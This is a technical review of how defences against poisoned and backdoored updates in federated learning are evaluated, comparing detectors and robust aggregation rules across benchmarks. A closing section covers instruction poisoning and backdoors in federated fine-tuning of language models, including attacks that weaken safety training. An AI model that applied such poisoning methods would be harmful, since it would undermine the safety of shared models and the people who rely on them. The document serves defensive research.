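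Detectors that judge clients in every round also need a false positive rate measured over the whole run. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest clients in each round, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 63% of them at least once in 100 rounds. FLDetector's published rates count each client once, because the server stops at the first detection.

### Scoring the model

The basic measure for an aggregation rule is test accuracy, the share of test examples that the final model classifies correctly. Experimenters measure it with attackers present (accuracy under attack) and with the rule switched on and every client honest (no-attack accuracy). The operator's total loss is the sum of two parts:

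$$A_{\text{avg}} - A_{\text{attack}} = (A_{\text{avg}} - A_{\text{quiet}}) + (A_{\text{quiet}} - A_{\text{attack}})$$

Here $A_{\text{avg}}$ is the accuracy of plain averaging with no attack, $A_{\text{quiet}}$ is the rule's accuracy with no attack, and $A_{\text{attack}}$ is its accuracy under attack. The first bracket is the accuracy lost by using the rule when there is no attack, and the second is the further accuracy lost to the attack despite the rule.

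Papers that report only the accuracy a rule loses under attack can make the rule look good even if it also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. In tests on handwritten digits by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, plain averaging reached 98.4% with no attack, and Krum reached 93.5%. Under an untargeted attack, Krum reached 92.8% once FLDetector had removed the clients it flagged. That is 0.7 points below Krum's own baseline, but 5.6 points below plain averaging.

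The first part can be much larger on harder data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) divided the CIFAR-10 photographs unevenly among 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, while Krum reached 46.9%.

The result also depends on which round's model the experimenters score. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. If an attack ruins the model in round 900, its score is still at least the accuracy it had in round 899. An operator could recover that accuracy only by testing the model regularly and keeping old copies.

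For backdoors, the measure is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{test inputs with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label}}{\text{all test inputs with the trigger}}$$

Experimenters should leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class when they measure the attack success rate. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, even a model with no backdoor would score about 10%. Zhang, Cao and colleagues describe adding the trigger to every test input, but they report rates as low as 0.3% on digits, so they presumably left those inputs out.

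### Why one set of scores does not predict the other

Suppose four detectors examine the ten clients from the example, of which eight are honest and two send −5. The table shows the result when the server removes the flagged clients and combines the rest, either by plain averaging or by the median. The mean of the honest clients' values is 1.15.

| Clients flagged | Detection accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | Average of the rest | Median of the rest |
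|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attackers | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.15 | 1.0 |
| Both attackers and the dialect writer | 90% | 12.5% | 0% | 67% | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| One attacker | 90% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Nobody | 80% | 0% | 100% | – | −0.08 | 0.95 |

The second and third detectors have the same detection accuracy, but with plain averaging, one gives a result more than twice as large as the other. With the median, their errors do not affect the result. The detector may therefore contribute little to a good model, so a paper that tests a detector only with a robust rule should also test the rule alone.

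In the FLDetector tests, two missed attackers did no harm when the server used the median, but three were enough to plant a backdoor under plain averaging.

A rule can also preserve test accuracy and still let a backdoor through. On CIFAR-10, the median alone kept its usual accuracy under the scaling attack, but the backdoor succeeded on 91.2% of inputs with the trigger. On FEMNIST, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 67.5% under the distributed backdoor attack, which succeeded 53.2% of the time. The increase may come from the normal examples that backdoor attackers also train on, since 28% fewer clients trained the no-attack model.

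A low success rate for one backdoor attack also does not necessarily carry over to another. On handwritten digits, the median held the scaling attack to a 0.5% success rate, but the A Little Is Enough attack succeeded on 100% of inputs. Test accuracy was 97.6% under the scaling attack and 97.8% under A Little Is Enough.

The false positive rate also doesn't show which honest clients the server flags. At a rate of 1%, the server may be flagging a few random users or every user who writes in a dialect.

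### When attackers are rare

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 clients, misses no attackers and has a false positive rate of 5%. With 280 attackers, it wrongly flags 36 of the 720 honest clients, so 280 of its 316 flags are right, a precision of 89%. With 10 attackers, it wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 honest clients, and its precision is only 17%.

| Attackers among 1,000 clients | Honest clients flagged | Precision | Detection accuracy | Detection accuracy if it flags nobody |
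|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 36 | 89% | 96.4% | 72% |
| 100 | 45 | 69% | 95.5% | 90% |
| 10 | About 50 | 17% | 95.1% | 99% |
| 1 | About 50 | 2% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but its flags go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. With 10 attackers, a detector that never flags anyone has a detection accuracy of 99%, higher than that of the detector that catches every attacker.

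To reach a precision of 90% with 10 attackers, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest client in 900. A typical experiment is too small to confirm such a low rate. FLDetector flagged none of the 72 honest clients in several tests, but a detector that wrongly flags 4% of honest clients on average would also flag none of the 72 about 5% of the time, if its errors were independent.

A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the server runs another test with a 5% false positive rate on the 60 or so flagged clients. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, only two or three honest clients fail both, and precision rises from 17% to about 80%. If both tests flag honest clients for having rare data, the second does not improve precision.

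### How many attackers to expect

Most papers use shares near the top of the table. FLDetector's 28% is typical, and *Back to the Drawing Board* reports a range of 20% to 50% for earlier work on untargeted attacks. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones, or 17% of the total.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such shares are unrealistic for systems with very many clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 for a cheap device, the hardware alone would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to break into the phones' software, avoid security checks and keep up with changes to the training system. Criminals with those skills could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware.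 An insider at the app's maker might reach a large share of phones, but could probably also control the server, which most methods assume is secure.

They therefore put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only corrupt training data, and 0.01% for those who write updates directly. For the keyboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones.

At those shares, corrupted data lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 0.1 to 2 points on three datasets. Attackers who wrote their own updates lowered it more, from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For FEMNIST, the paper reports a loss of 10 points in its introduction but about 2 in its detailed results. Robust rules lost less than 1 point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Norm clipping did as well as Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, which need more computation.

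The result for plain averaging is weaker than it looks. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker, and a run of 1,000 rounds has a 99% chance of including at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that one attacker sending an arbitrarily large update can ruin an averaged model. But they score the model at its best round, which may have come before any such update. This is less of a problem for the norm clipping result, because a single clipped update can do less damage. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, norm clipping lost less than 5 points.

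The argument about cost also assumes that the operator already blocks fake accounts. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) object in *Fake or Compromised?* that the realistic share of malicious clients depends on how attackers get in. If they have to take over real devices, less than 1% is reasonable. If they can register fake clients, which they can run in bulk as simulated phones on one computer, the share can exceed 10%. They think large, well-protected apps are safe from this, but systems built on third-party software may not be. They also describe a mixed attack, in which an attacker takes over a few real devices and uses their data to make many fake clients more convincing. Houmansadr also co-wrote the paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues, so this is partly a refinement by the same group.

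*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) likewise says that fake clients are simple to register, though some systems check identities or limit how many new clients can join per round. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests what happens without such checks. A defence based on the median length of updates failed when 15 fake participants joined ten hospitals, because the median then came from a fake update. FoolsGold gave less weight to the real hospitals once the fakes added random noise to their updates, because the hospitals' updates were then more alike than the fake ones. When most participants are fake, checking who may join is more useful than a better detector.

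In a group of ten hospitals, a single attacker is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think attackers who write their own updates are unlikely there, because the members have contracts and professional IT staff, and an attack would require one hospital to break the law or several to collude. *XFED* (2026) also calls large-scale collusion between organisations impractical, but treats attackers who act separately as a serious threat. The operator of such a consortium needs to estimate how often a member turns malicious or gets hacked. If that is rare, most alarms will be false, as they are when attackers are rare among phones.

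Some later tests use realistic shares of malicious clients. For example, *BadSampler* (2024), which presents a new attack, adopts the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. But their argument covers only untargeted attacks. Zhang, Cao and colleagues point out that a single malicious client can plant a backdoor in a model trained with plain averaging, so a small share is less reassuring for backdoor attacks.

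### What fifty papers tested

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments in 50 papers on defences of both kinds and identifies six common weaknesses.

| Weakness | How common | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% test only on MNIST digits | The model may resist the attack without any defence |
| Similar client data | About 50% use IID data | Malicious updates stand out more |
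| Slow training | About 40% use one training step per round | Attackers have more rounds in which to do damage |
| Small systems only | 24% test settings with very many clients | Attacker shares and costs may be unrealistic |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | A weak defence looks strong |
| Overall accuracy only | 4% report accuracy per client | Harm to particular clients stays hidden |

The 30% figure may be too high. A table in an earlier draft of *Decoding FL Defenses* lists the datasets for each paper, and only seven of the 50 used MNIST alone. The 40% figure for simple attacks includes random noise, reversed updates and swapped labels.

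They then retested three methods, usually with 20% of clients malicious, starting with the trimmed mean. When clients took several training steps per round, the Trim attack lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points on MNIST but by up to 50 on CIFAR-10. With one step per round, accuracy on MNIST fell by 12 points. On clothing images, how they divided the data among clients mattered as much as the dataset. One common method, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues also used for FLDetector, puts clients in groups and gives everyone in a group similar data. At its most uneven setting, the attack lowered accuracy from 84% to 75%. Another method gives clients different amounts of data and different numbers of classes, as real users have. At its most uneven, accuracy fell from 86% to 59%, and to 51% under a stronger attack that adjusts to the honest updates in each round.

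The second was FLDetector. After Khan and colleagues made small changes to the images or labels, it still detected every attacker on MNIST and clothing images, with no false positives. On FEMNIST it missed every attacker, although it had missed none there in 2022. Khan and colleagues attribute the misses to the wide spread of honest updates, which can make malicious ones hard to distinguish.

The FLDetector paper also presents an attack that keeps malicious updates close to the ones FLDetector predicts. The earlier draft gives the error rates in the table for 20% malicious clients, and the detection accuracy can be calculated from them.

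| Dataset | Training per round | Honest clients flagged | Attackers missed | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One step | 45% | 100% | 44% |
| MNIST | Several steps | 1% | 100% | 79% |
| Clothing images | One step | 62% | 30% | 44% |
| Clothing images | Several steps | 6% | 100% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | One step | 35% | 33% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Several steps | 17% | 67% | 73% |
| FEMNIST | Either | 0% | 100% | 80% |

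FLDetector never did better than the 80% that flagging nobody would give. These results are bad for the detector, but they don't measure what the missed attackers did to the model. In the 2022 tests, a backdoor attack designed to evade FLDetector also lost most of its effect. Khan and colleagues report only the two error rates for their attack, so it isn't clear how much damage it does.

The third was FedRecover, which repairs a model after a detector has identified the attackers. The server stores every client's updates during the original training, then repeats the training without the attackers. It estimates most of the honest clients' new updates from the stored ones and requests real ones only occasionally. On MNIST, this raised accuracy from 80% after an attack to 91%, close to the original 92%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models were 11 and 19 points less accurate than the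 originals.

The repair also depends on good detection. On FEMNIST, when the detector missed 30% of attackers and wrongly flagged 30% of honest clients, the repaired model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack. Restarting training with the honest clients often worked better. With the same number of real updates, a restart reached about 80% accuracy on FEMNIST, while FedRecover reached about 76%. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes of storage for one digit-reading task. An operator with a fast training algorithm has little reason to prefer FedRecover to a restart.

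Khan and colleagues also tested plain averaging on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with over 300,000 users as clients and 50 of them in each round. The Trim attack had no effect when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. They conclude that averaging is robust at this scale, but the attack was probably too weak to test that. With 1% of clients malicious, about 40% of rounds include an attacker, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that one attacker can make a plain average equal any value. A larger update would presumably have ruined the model, so the test has one of the six weaknesses in the survey.

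### A test in five steps

An operator can avoid most of these problems by running tests in the following order, with the same data, training settings and number of rounds each time.

1. **Plain averaging with every client honest.** This gives the baseline. The data should resemble the operator's own, preferably with real users as clients, and the training algorithm should be the one the operator will use. A badly tuned baseline makes every method look cheaper than it is.
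2. **The method with every client honest.** The difference from the first step is the cost of the method in quiet rounds. For a detector, the operator should also count how many clients it flags and look at what those clients have in common. If it flags the same ones in repeated runs, it is probably reacting to their data.
3. **The method under several attacks.** These should include untargeted attacks, backdoors, ordinary faults such as wrong labels, and attackers who behave well for part of the run. At least one attack should come from someone who knows the method and has tried to defeat it. Plain averaging should face the same attacks, because an attack that doesn't hurt it can't show that the method works. Shared collections of attacks, such as the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, make it harder to choose only easy ones.
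4. **Different kinds of data and shares of attackers.** The operator should start with similar clients and make them more uneven, and start with a single attacker and add more until the method fails. The method's settings should stay fixed, since a server that knows the true number of attackers has information it won't have in practice. For detectors, precision should be worked out for the share the operator really expects.
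5. **Accuracy for each client.** The operator should repeat the comparisons client by client and look at the worst-served tenth, as well as at any group known to have rare data.

The last step can change how a method is judged. In the quiet round of the example, let each client's error be half the squared distance between the parameter and that client's best value. Replacing the mean of 1.12 with the median of 1.0 raises the average error only from 0.096 to 0.103, but the dialect writer's error rises from 0.82 to 0.98, and the average error of the other nine falls.

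The FEMNIST tests in the earlier draft of *Decoding FL Defenses* show a similar spread. With the trimmed mean, an attack lowered the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients had an accuracy below 66%. Accuracy per class matters for the same reason. When Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 examples from every class but one, the model's overall accuracy was 68%, but its average over the ten classes was 52%. Under attack, the overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% on balanced data, but the average over classes fell to 27%.

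## What comparative tests have found

Most papers test a new method against a few older ones, using data and attacks that the new method's designers picked. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built FLPoison, the benchmark in their 2025 survey, to run many methods under the same conditions. They tested every combination of its 15 attacks and 17 defences on two datasets, with two training schemes and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings.

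The experiments used LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST digits and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs. All clients took part in every round and took either one training step per round or several. For the non-IID data, a random draw decided how much of each class a client received.

Eight of the attacks are model poisoning, in which attackers write their updates directly, mostly to lower the model's accuracy. The other seven start from corrupted training data, and six of those plant a backdoor.

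### Accuracy under model poisoning

The table gives average accuracy for plain averaging and seven of the defences. DeepSight, not covered in earlier sections, is a filter that estimates what data each client trained on by comparing how clients' models respond to random inputs.

| Method | What the server does | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Reweights clients by agreement with clean data | 92.0% | 72.0% |
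| DnC | Filters clients | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| Median | Takes the median of each parameter | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| FLAME | Filters clients, then clips the rest | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| Krum | Uses one client's update | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Plain averaging | Averages everyone | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Auror | Filters clients | 73.8% | 55.8% |
| DeepSight | Filters clients | 66.3% | 52.9% |

The four best methods included two filters, a median and a reweighting method, so neither detection nor robust aggregation was clearly better. The results for filters also depended on the dataset. The filters Auror and DeepSight did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 but beat plain averaging on MNIST. The methods that did worse than plain averaging on MNIST were all robust aggregation rules: Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, bucketing and Bulyan, which selects several updates with Krum and then, for each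 parameter, averages the values nearest the median.

Some attacks barely hurt a plain average, so a defence that discards honest clients can do worse than plain averaging. In inner product manipulation, the attackers send the negative of the honest mean, multiplied by a factor. With a factor of 0.5, each attacker in the ten-client example sends −0.575, and the plain mean falls from 1.15 to 0.81. The model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

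FLTrust leads because its server holds clean data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues say the method benefits from that data following the same distribution as the clients' data, which is close to the best case for FLTrust. An operator whose clean data misses some kinds of client should expect less from it, and one with no clean data has to choose among the other methods. The gaps between those on CIFAR-10 are small, with DnC, the median and FLAME within 2.4 points of one another.

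The published averages also make weak methods look slightly better, because each average seems to include the run with no attack as well as the eight runs with one. The averages match the benchmark's attack-by-attack results only if that run is included.

### The fall from IID to non-IID data

The averages in the last table combine four quite different settings. The next table separates them for CIFAR-10.

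| Method | One step, IID | One step, non-IID | Several steps, IID | Several steps, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |
| DnC | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| Krum | 65.8% | 43.9% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Plain averaging | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Auror | 65.9% | 28.7% | 67.5% | 61.2% |
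| DeepSight | 64.0% | 23.6% | 71.2% | – |

Auror beat plain averaging in three settings out of four, and DeepSight in two out of three. Their average scores are poor because of one setting, non-IID data with one training step per round, where both did less than half as well as on IID data. DeepSight's average also leaves out the fourth setting, where it has no result. The averages therefore understate both how well these filters work when clients are similar and how badly they do when clients are very different.

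On non-IID data, some filters did much better when clients took several training steps per round. DnC gained 23 points and Auror more than 32, while FLTrust gained less than 2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that taking several steps evens out small deviations in the updates and makes large ones easier to detect.

In the benchmark, certain attacks caused the steeper fall on MNIST. With one step per round and no attack, uneven data lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, averaged over all the methods. Under Min-Max, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 27.6%, and under A Little Is Enough from 88.7% to 31.6%. When attackers sent random noise, accuracy rose with uneven data, from 58.0% to 66.2%.

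The attacks that gained most from non-IID data scale with the spread of honest updates. Min-Max attackers, for example, can send updates as extreme as the widest gap between honest clients allows. Without the dialect writer's update of 2.4, the attackers in the example could send at most 1.1. With it, they can each send 2.4, which raises the plain mean from 1.15 to 1.40. Random noise doesn't adapt to the spread, so it gains nothing from a wider one.

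FLTrust lost the least accuracy on MNIST, falling from 94% to 90% averaged over both training schemes, while DnC fell from 96% to 70% and the median from 89% to 56%. FLTrust compares each client's update with the server's, so disagreement among honest clients does less to hide attackers.

### Backdoors

The ranking changes against the seven attacks that use corrupted data. The table gives the average attack success rate on both datasets and accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

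| Method | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 8.6% | 68.0% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
| Bulyan | 27.8% | 11.3% | 65.3% |
| DnC | 53.2% | 17.6% | 69.5% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% | 67.8% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 46.3% | 71.3% |
| Median | 42.4% | 54.5% | 73.7% |
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 57.9% | 64.2% |

Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FLAME performed best overall. Only FLAME was designed to defend against backdoors. The other three come from work on untargeted attacks, but they performed poorly against those attacks on digit data.

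These methods all leave out whole clients. Methods that keep every client and limit each one's influence mostly failed to stop the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 52% of targeted inputs with the geometric median, 55% with norm clipping, 60% with centred clipping and 62% with the trimmed mean, compared with 58% with plain averaging. A backdoor needs only modest, steady changes to the right parameters, so a method that shrinks those changes without removing them can still leave enough for the attack to work. The choice between detection and robust aggregation therefore seems to matter more for backdoors than for attacks on overall accuracy, and removing clients seems to work better against backdoors.

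FLTrust had the lowest attack success rate of the 17 defences on digits but stopped few attacks on photographs, perhaps because a backdoored update that also learns the normal task points in much the same direction as the server's own update.

The best defences also weakened on non-IID data. On MNIST, averaged over both training schemes, the attack success rate rose from 16% to 42% with Krum and from 9% to 35% with FLAME. Zhang, Liu and colleagues score each defence by adding the share of normal accuracy it preserves to the share of triggered inputs on which the attack fails, so a perfect defence scores 2. FLAME and Multi-Krum scored highest, at about 1.75, which a method would get, for example, by keeping 95% of its accuracy and letting 20% of triggered inputs through.

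### What the benchmark leaves out

FLPoison reports the effect on the model but not which clients the server removed. It gives no false positive or false negative rates, so it can't show whether Auror failed on non-IID photographs by missing attackers or by discarding honest clients. It is therefore of little help to an operator who wants to identify suspected attackers.

The test setup also favours some methods. Zhang, Liu and colleagues mostly kept the settings from each method's original paper and did not tune them for every combination. As a result, FoolsGold did not run at all on CIFAR-10, and DeepSight failed to run in several cases. One of the eight model poisoning attacks was designed to find a harmful update that Krum will choose, but none was designed against FLTrust or FLAME.

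In a separate test on digits, the attackers' share rose from 5 of 50 clients to 24. Accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Krum's original guarantee covers at most 23 attackers among 50 clients, so a failure at 24 is weak evidence of how it performs in ordinary use. FLTrust and DnC weakened most against backdoors as the attackers' share grew.

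The methods differed far more in computing time than in accuracy. On digits, DeepSight took 1.7 million times as long as plain averaging, because it tests clients' models on up to 20,000 random inputs. FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long, DnC 735 times and Auror 194 times, while most of the rules based on medians or distances took 15 to 53 times as long. Averaging a small network takes almost no time, so even taking 50 times as long may not matter if the server waits minutes for its clients.

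Both networks are small by current standards, and both tasks are sorting images into ten classes. The most serious limit is that the results are averaged over eight attacks. Attackers don't choose among these at random, so an operator needs to know a method's worst result.

### Attack by attack: the 2023 study

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) is an older and smaller study that reports every result separately. It compared eight methods with plain averaging, using 20 clients, five of them malicious. Its non-IID data was much more uneven than FLPoison's, and some clients had no examples of some classes.

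One of the methods is a simple filter that sorts clients into two groups by the angle between their updates and averages the larger group. The researchers added their own version, which first clips every update to the median length seen so far. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when clients took 50 steps per round. "Average" and "worst" cover six attacks, counting inner product manipulation twice, once with a factor of 0.5 and once with a factor of 100.

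| Method | IID, no attack | IID, average | IID, worst | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 80% | 42% | 10% | 63% | 33% |
| Krum | 72% | 69% | 55% | 27% | 25% |
| Geometric median | 73% | 59% | 10% | 28% | 22% |
| Median | 81% | 73% | 65% | 58% | 37% |
| Trimmed mean | 81% | 71% | 61% | 63% | 40% |
| Centred clipping | 80% | 45% | 10% | 63% | 34% |
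| Filter by angle | 80% | 44% | 10% | 61% | 33% |
| Clip, then filter by angle | 80% | 76% | 63% | 63% | 44% |

A result of 10% is no better than guessing. The geometric median averaged 59%, but it failed completely under sign flipping and scored around 70% in most other tests. The filter alone did little better than plain averaging because it ignores the length of updates, so a single very large update that slips through can ruin the model. Clipping the updates first removed that danger, and the combination of clipping and filtering had the best average of the methods tested on both kinds of data.

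When clients took one step per round on IID photographs, it kept at least 74% accuracy under five attacks but fell to 10% under A Little Is Enough. The average across all six attacks is 67%, which obscures that failure.

When every client was honest, Krum and the median both fell to 10% accuracy on non-IID photographs with one step per round, while plain averaging reached 81%. Other researchers had measured smaller losses without attackers on digits. The trimmed mean seems to avoid such losses, but its accuracy on digits without attackers matches plain averaging to the second decimal place in all four settings. The server probably trimmed nothing in those tests because there were no attackers, but a real server would not know that.

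On non-IID digits, an attack sometimes raised accuracy. With one step per round, Krum's accuracy was 79% with no attack and 94% under A Little Is Enough. The attackers all send the same update, close to the honest mean, so Krum probably chose that update, which represented the clients better than any single honest client's did. The weak version of inner product manipulation left plain averaging's accuracy at 95% but cut the median's to 16%.

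### Newer filters, and data that isn't images

Clustering filters have improved since Auror. In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three recent ones, including their own, with older methods. When every client was honest, plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and all three filters stayed within 1 percentage point of that. Krum reached 73.5% and the median 62.1%.

They also trained a news recommender on the reading habits of Microsoft News users. The score is the chance that the model ranks an article the user clicked above one the user ignored, so guessing gives 50%. With no attack, plain averaging scored 65.2%, the three filters between 64.6% and 65.2%, and FLTrust 62.7%. The two classic robust rules, Krum and the median, scored 52.9% and 54.1%, losing most of the improvement over guessing.

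Accuracy under attack varied greatly between filters. When up to 10% of clients used the A Little Is Enough attack on CIFAR-10, the filter FLGuardian, which compares clients layer by layer, kept 80.4% accuracy. DPFLA, a filter that splits clients into two groups and trusts the larger, kept 39.5%. Krum kept 73.3% and FLTrust 56.5%.

EnCAgg kept about 81% accuracy whether up to 10% or up to 60% of clients were malicious, while every other method fell to about 20% or below at the higher share. But its server knows in advance that certain clients are honest. There are at least two of these, and at most half of all the honest clients, so with 20 clients and 12 attackers the server knows two to four of the eight honest ones. A fair comparison would include a server that averages only the updates from these known clients. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use this method as a fallback in rounds where clustering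 fails, but they don't give its accuracy in their tables, so we can't tell how much of EnCAgg's result comes from its filter and how much from knowing which clients are honest.

### Combining several methods

If each method fails under some attack, a server could run several and choose among them. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways to do this, using both filters and robust rules.

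In the first version, the server applies every method to the same updates in each round, tests each resulting model on 100 clean held-out examples, and keeps the one with the lowest error. In the second version, which needs no clean data, the server passes the results of the separate methods to FreqFed, a filter that treats each update like a sound signal, keeps its low frequencies, and looks for the largest group of updates whose low frequencies are similar.

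In the ten-client example, a server might use clean examples to choose between the plain mean (−0.08), the median (0.95) and Multi-Krum (1.15). It would reject the plain mean immediately. But if the clean examples contain only ordinary text, the best value for them is 0.97, the average of the ordinary honest clients, so the server would pick the median even though Multi-Krum's 1.15 is exactly correct. Choosing by clean data therefore protects the model from attackers but ignores whatever that data leaves out.

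Yue and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks, using 30 clients with non-IID data. No method was best throughout, and each failed against at least one attack. Centred clipping failed under an attack aimed at its use of past rounds. DnC was fairly robust to several untargeted attacks on clothing images but not to backdoors. Both hybrids lost less than 10 points of accuracy on average across the attacks, even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious.

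They also let attackers mix methods, which most earlier tests had not done. FreqFed resisted inner product manipulation and a backdoor attack called Neurotoxin when attackers used only one of them. When half the attackers used one and half used the other, its clustering failed. The hybrids resisted such mixtures, and also resisted attackers who switched methods between rounds.

The hybrids added little computing time. On CIFAR-10 they took 1.3 and 1.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 for Krum, and a server could run the methods in parallel.

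They then designed an attack against their own defence. The attacker predicts the next shared model, searches near it for the model with the lowest accuracy, and sends updates that would move the average there. These updates have no unusual length, reversed signs or added noise for the component methods to detect. With 30% to 50% of clients malicious, this attack lowered the first hybrid's accuracy by 5 to 15 points more than the best existing attacks did. Hybrids improve worst-case performance, but an attacker who knows which methods they combine can still look for updates that all of them miss. Yue and colleagues measure harm by test accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether a backdoor worked.

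### More attackers or a split trigger?

Comparative tests also depend on what their attacks measure. A standard test for both detectors and aggregation rules is the distributed backdoor, in which several attackers each train on one piece of the trigger. Earlier researchers reported that this attack is stronger and harder to detect than one attacker with the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, point out that this comparison changes two things, because the distributed attack both splits the trigger and uses more attackers.

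A review of 19 studies of coordinated backdoors found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger. The reviewers then made this comparison in 875 training runs, mostly with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. Increasing the number of attackers from one to four, or to 14 in some runs, raised the attack success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when the attackers had an equal chance to tune their training in both versions. In a close copy of the original setting, the success rate of one attacker acting four times was within 6.1 points of that of four attackers acting once each.

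FLPoison's results fit this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared the distributed attack with a plain backdoor, in which every attacker uses the full trigger. On average, the plain backdoor succeeded 73% of the time on digits and 74% on photographs, while the distributed attack succeeded 40% and 63% of the time.

Splitting the trigger matters in some cases. When the researchers put the four pieces in the corners of the image instead of close together, the split trigger beat the whole one on CIFAR-10 in every repetition, by 16.6 points on average after 100 further rounds without attackers. Models trained on pieces also responded to a single piece nearly as well as to the full trigger. A defence that passes a test with the full trigger may therefore leave smaller triggers working, though this didn't happen in Lian and colleagues' repairs.

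Their most useful table for choosing between detection and robust aggregation lists the share of malicious updates that each method let through alongside what the attack achieved. It covers CIFAR-10 with four attackers who all used the whole trigger. If clients were selected at random, the attackers would send about 80 updates over the 200 rounds of the attack.

| Method | Malicious updates let through | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
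|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5% (about 4) | 9% | 84.5% |
| FLTrust | 64% (about 51) | 21% | 86.5% |
| FLAME | 22% (about 17) | 28% | 81.5% |
| Clipping and noise | 100% (about 80) | 71% | 86.6% |

FLTrust let through three times as many malicious updates as FLAME, but the backdoor succeeded slightly less often against FLTrust. FLTrust gives suspicious updates a low weight and rescales them to a fixed length, so those it lets through have less than full influence. FLAME would score far better than FLTrust if the two were compared as detectors. On digits, FLAME let through a similar share of malicious updates, 20%, but the backdoor succeeded on only 0.1% of inputs.

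These tests used five repetitions per setting and small image patches as triggers. The attackers did not adapt to the defences, so FLTrust's good result may not hold against attackers who do.

### Language models

In federated fine-tuning, clients adapt an existing language model, and the attacks look different. *FedDetox* (2026) describes instruction poisoning, in which malicious clients train on instructions paired with unsafe answers and so weaken the shared model's safety training. It cites earlier work in which the usual robust aggregation rules failed to stop this. It also cites a result in which poisoning as little as 0.5% of the examples corrupted a common form of safety training that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

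A rule that looks for outliers has difficulty detecting a harmful client whose update resembles that of an honest client with unusual text. *FedDetox* mainly addresses clients who don't know their data contains toxic material, so there is no malice to detect. It cleans the data on each device before training, which suits careless clients, but an attacker could skip that step.

Other researchers still try to detect malicious clients. *FedGraph* (2026) proposes a server that clusters clients, much as FLAME does, and reports that this reduces backdoors in fine-tuned language models while keeping their performance on the main task. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) examines whether the server can recognise malicious clients from their LoRA updates, the small sets of added weights that clients train in place of the whole model.

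FLPoison's ranking may not carry over to fine-tuning language models, where the updates come from a small set of added weights and the harm may lie in how a model answers a few kinds of request. Average accuracy over ten image classes does not measure that harm. An operator would have to rerun the comparison with poisoned instructions and plain averaging as the baseline, and check the model's refusals as well as its accuracy.
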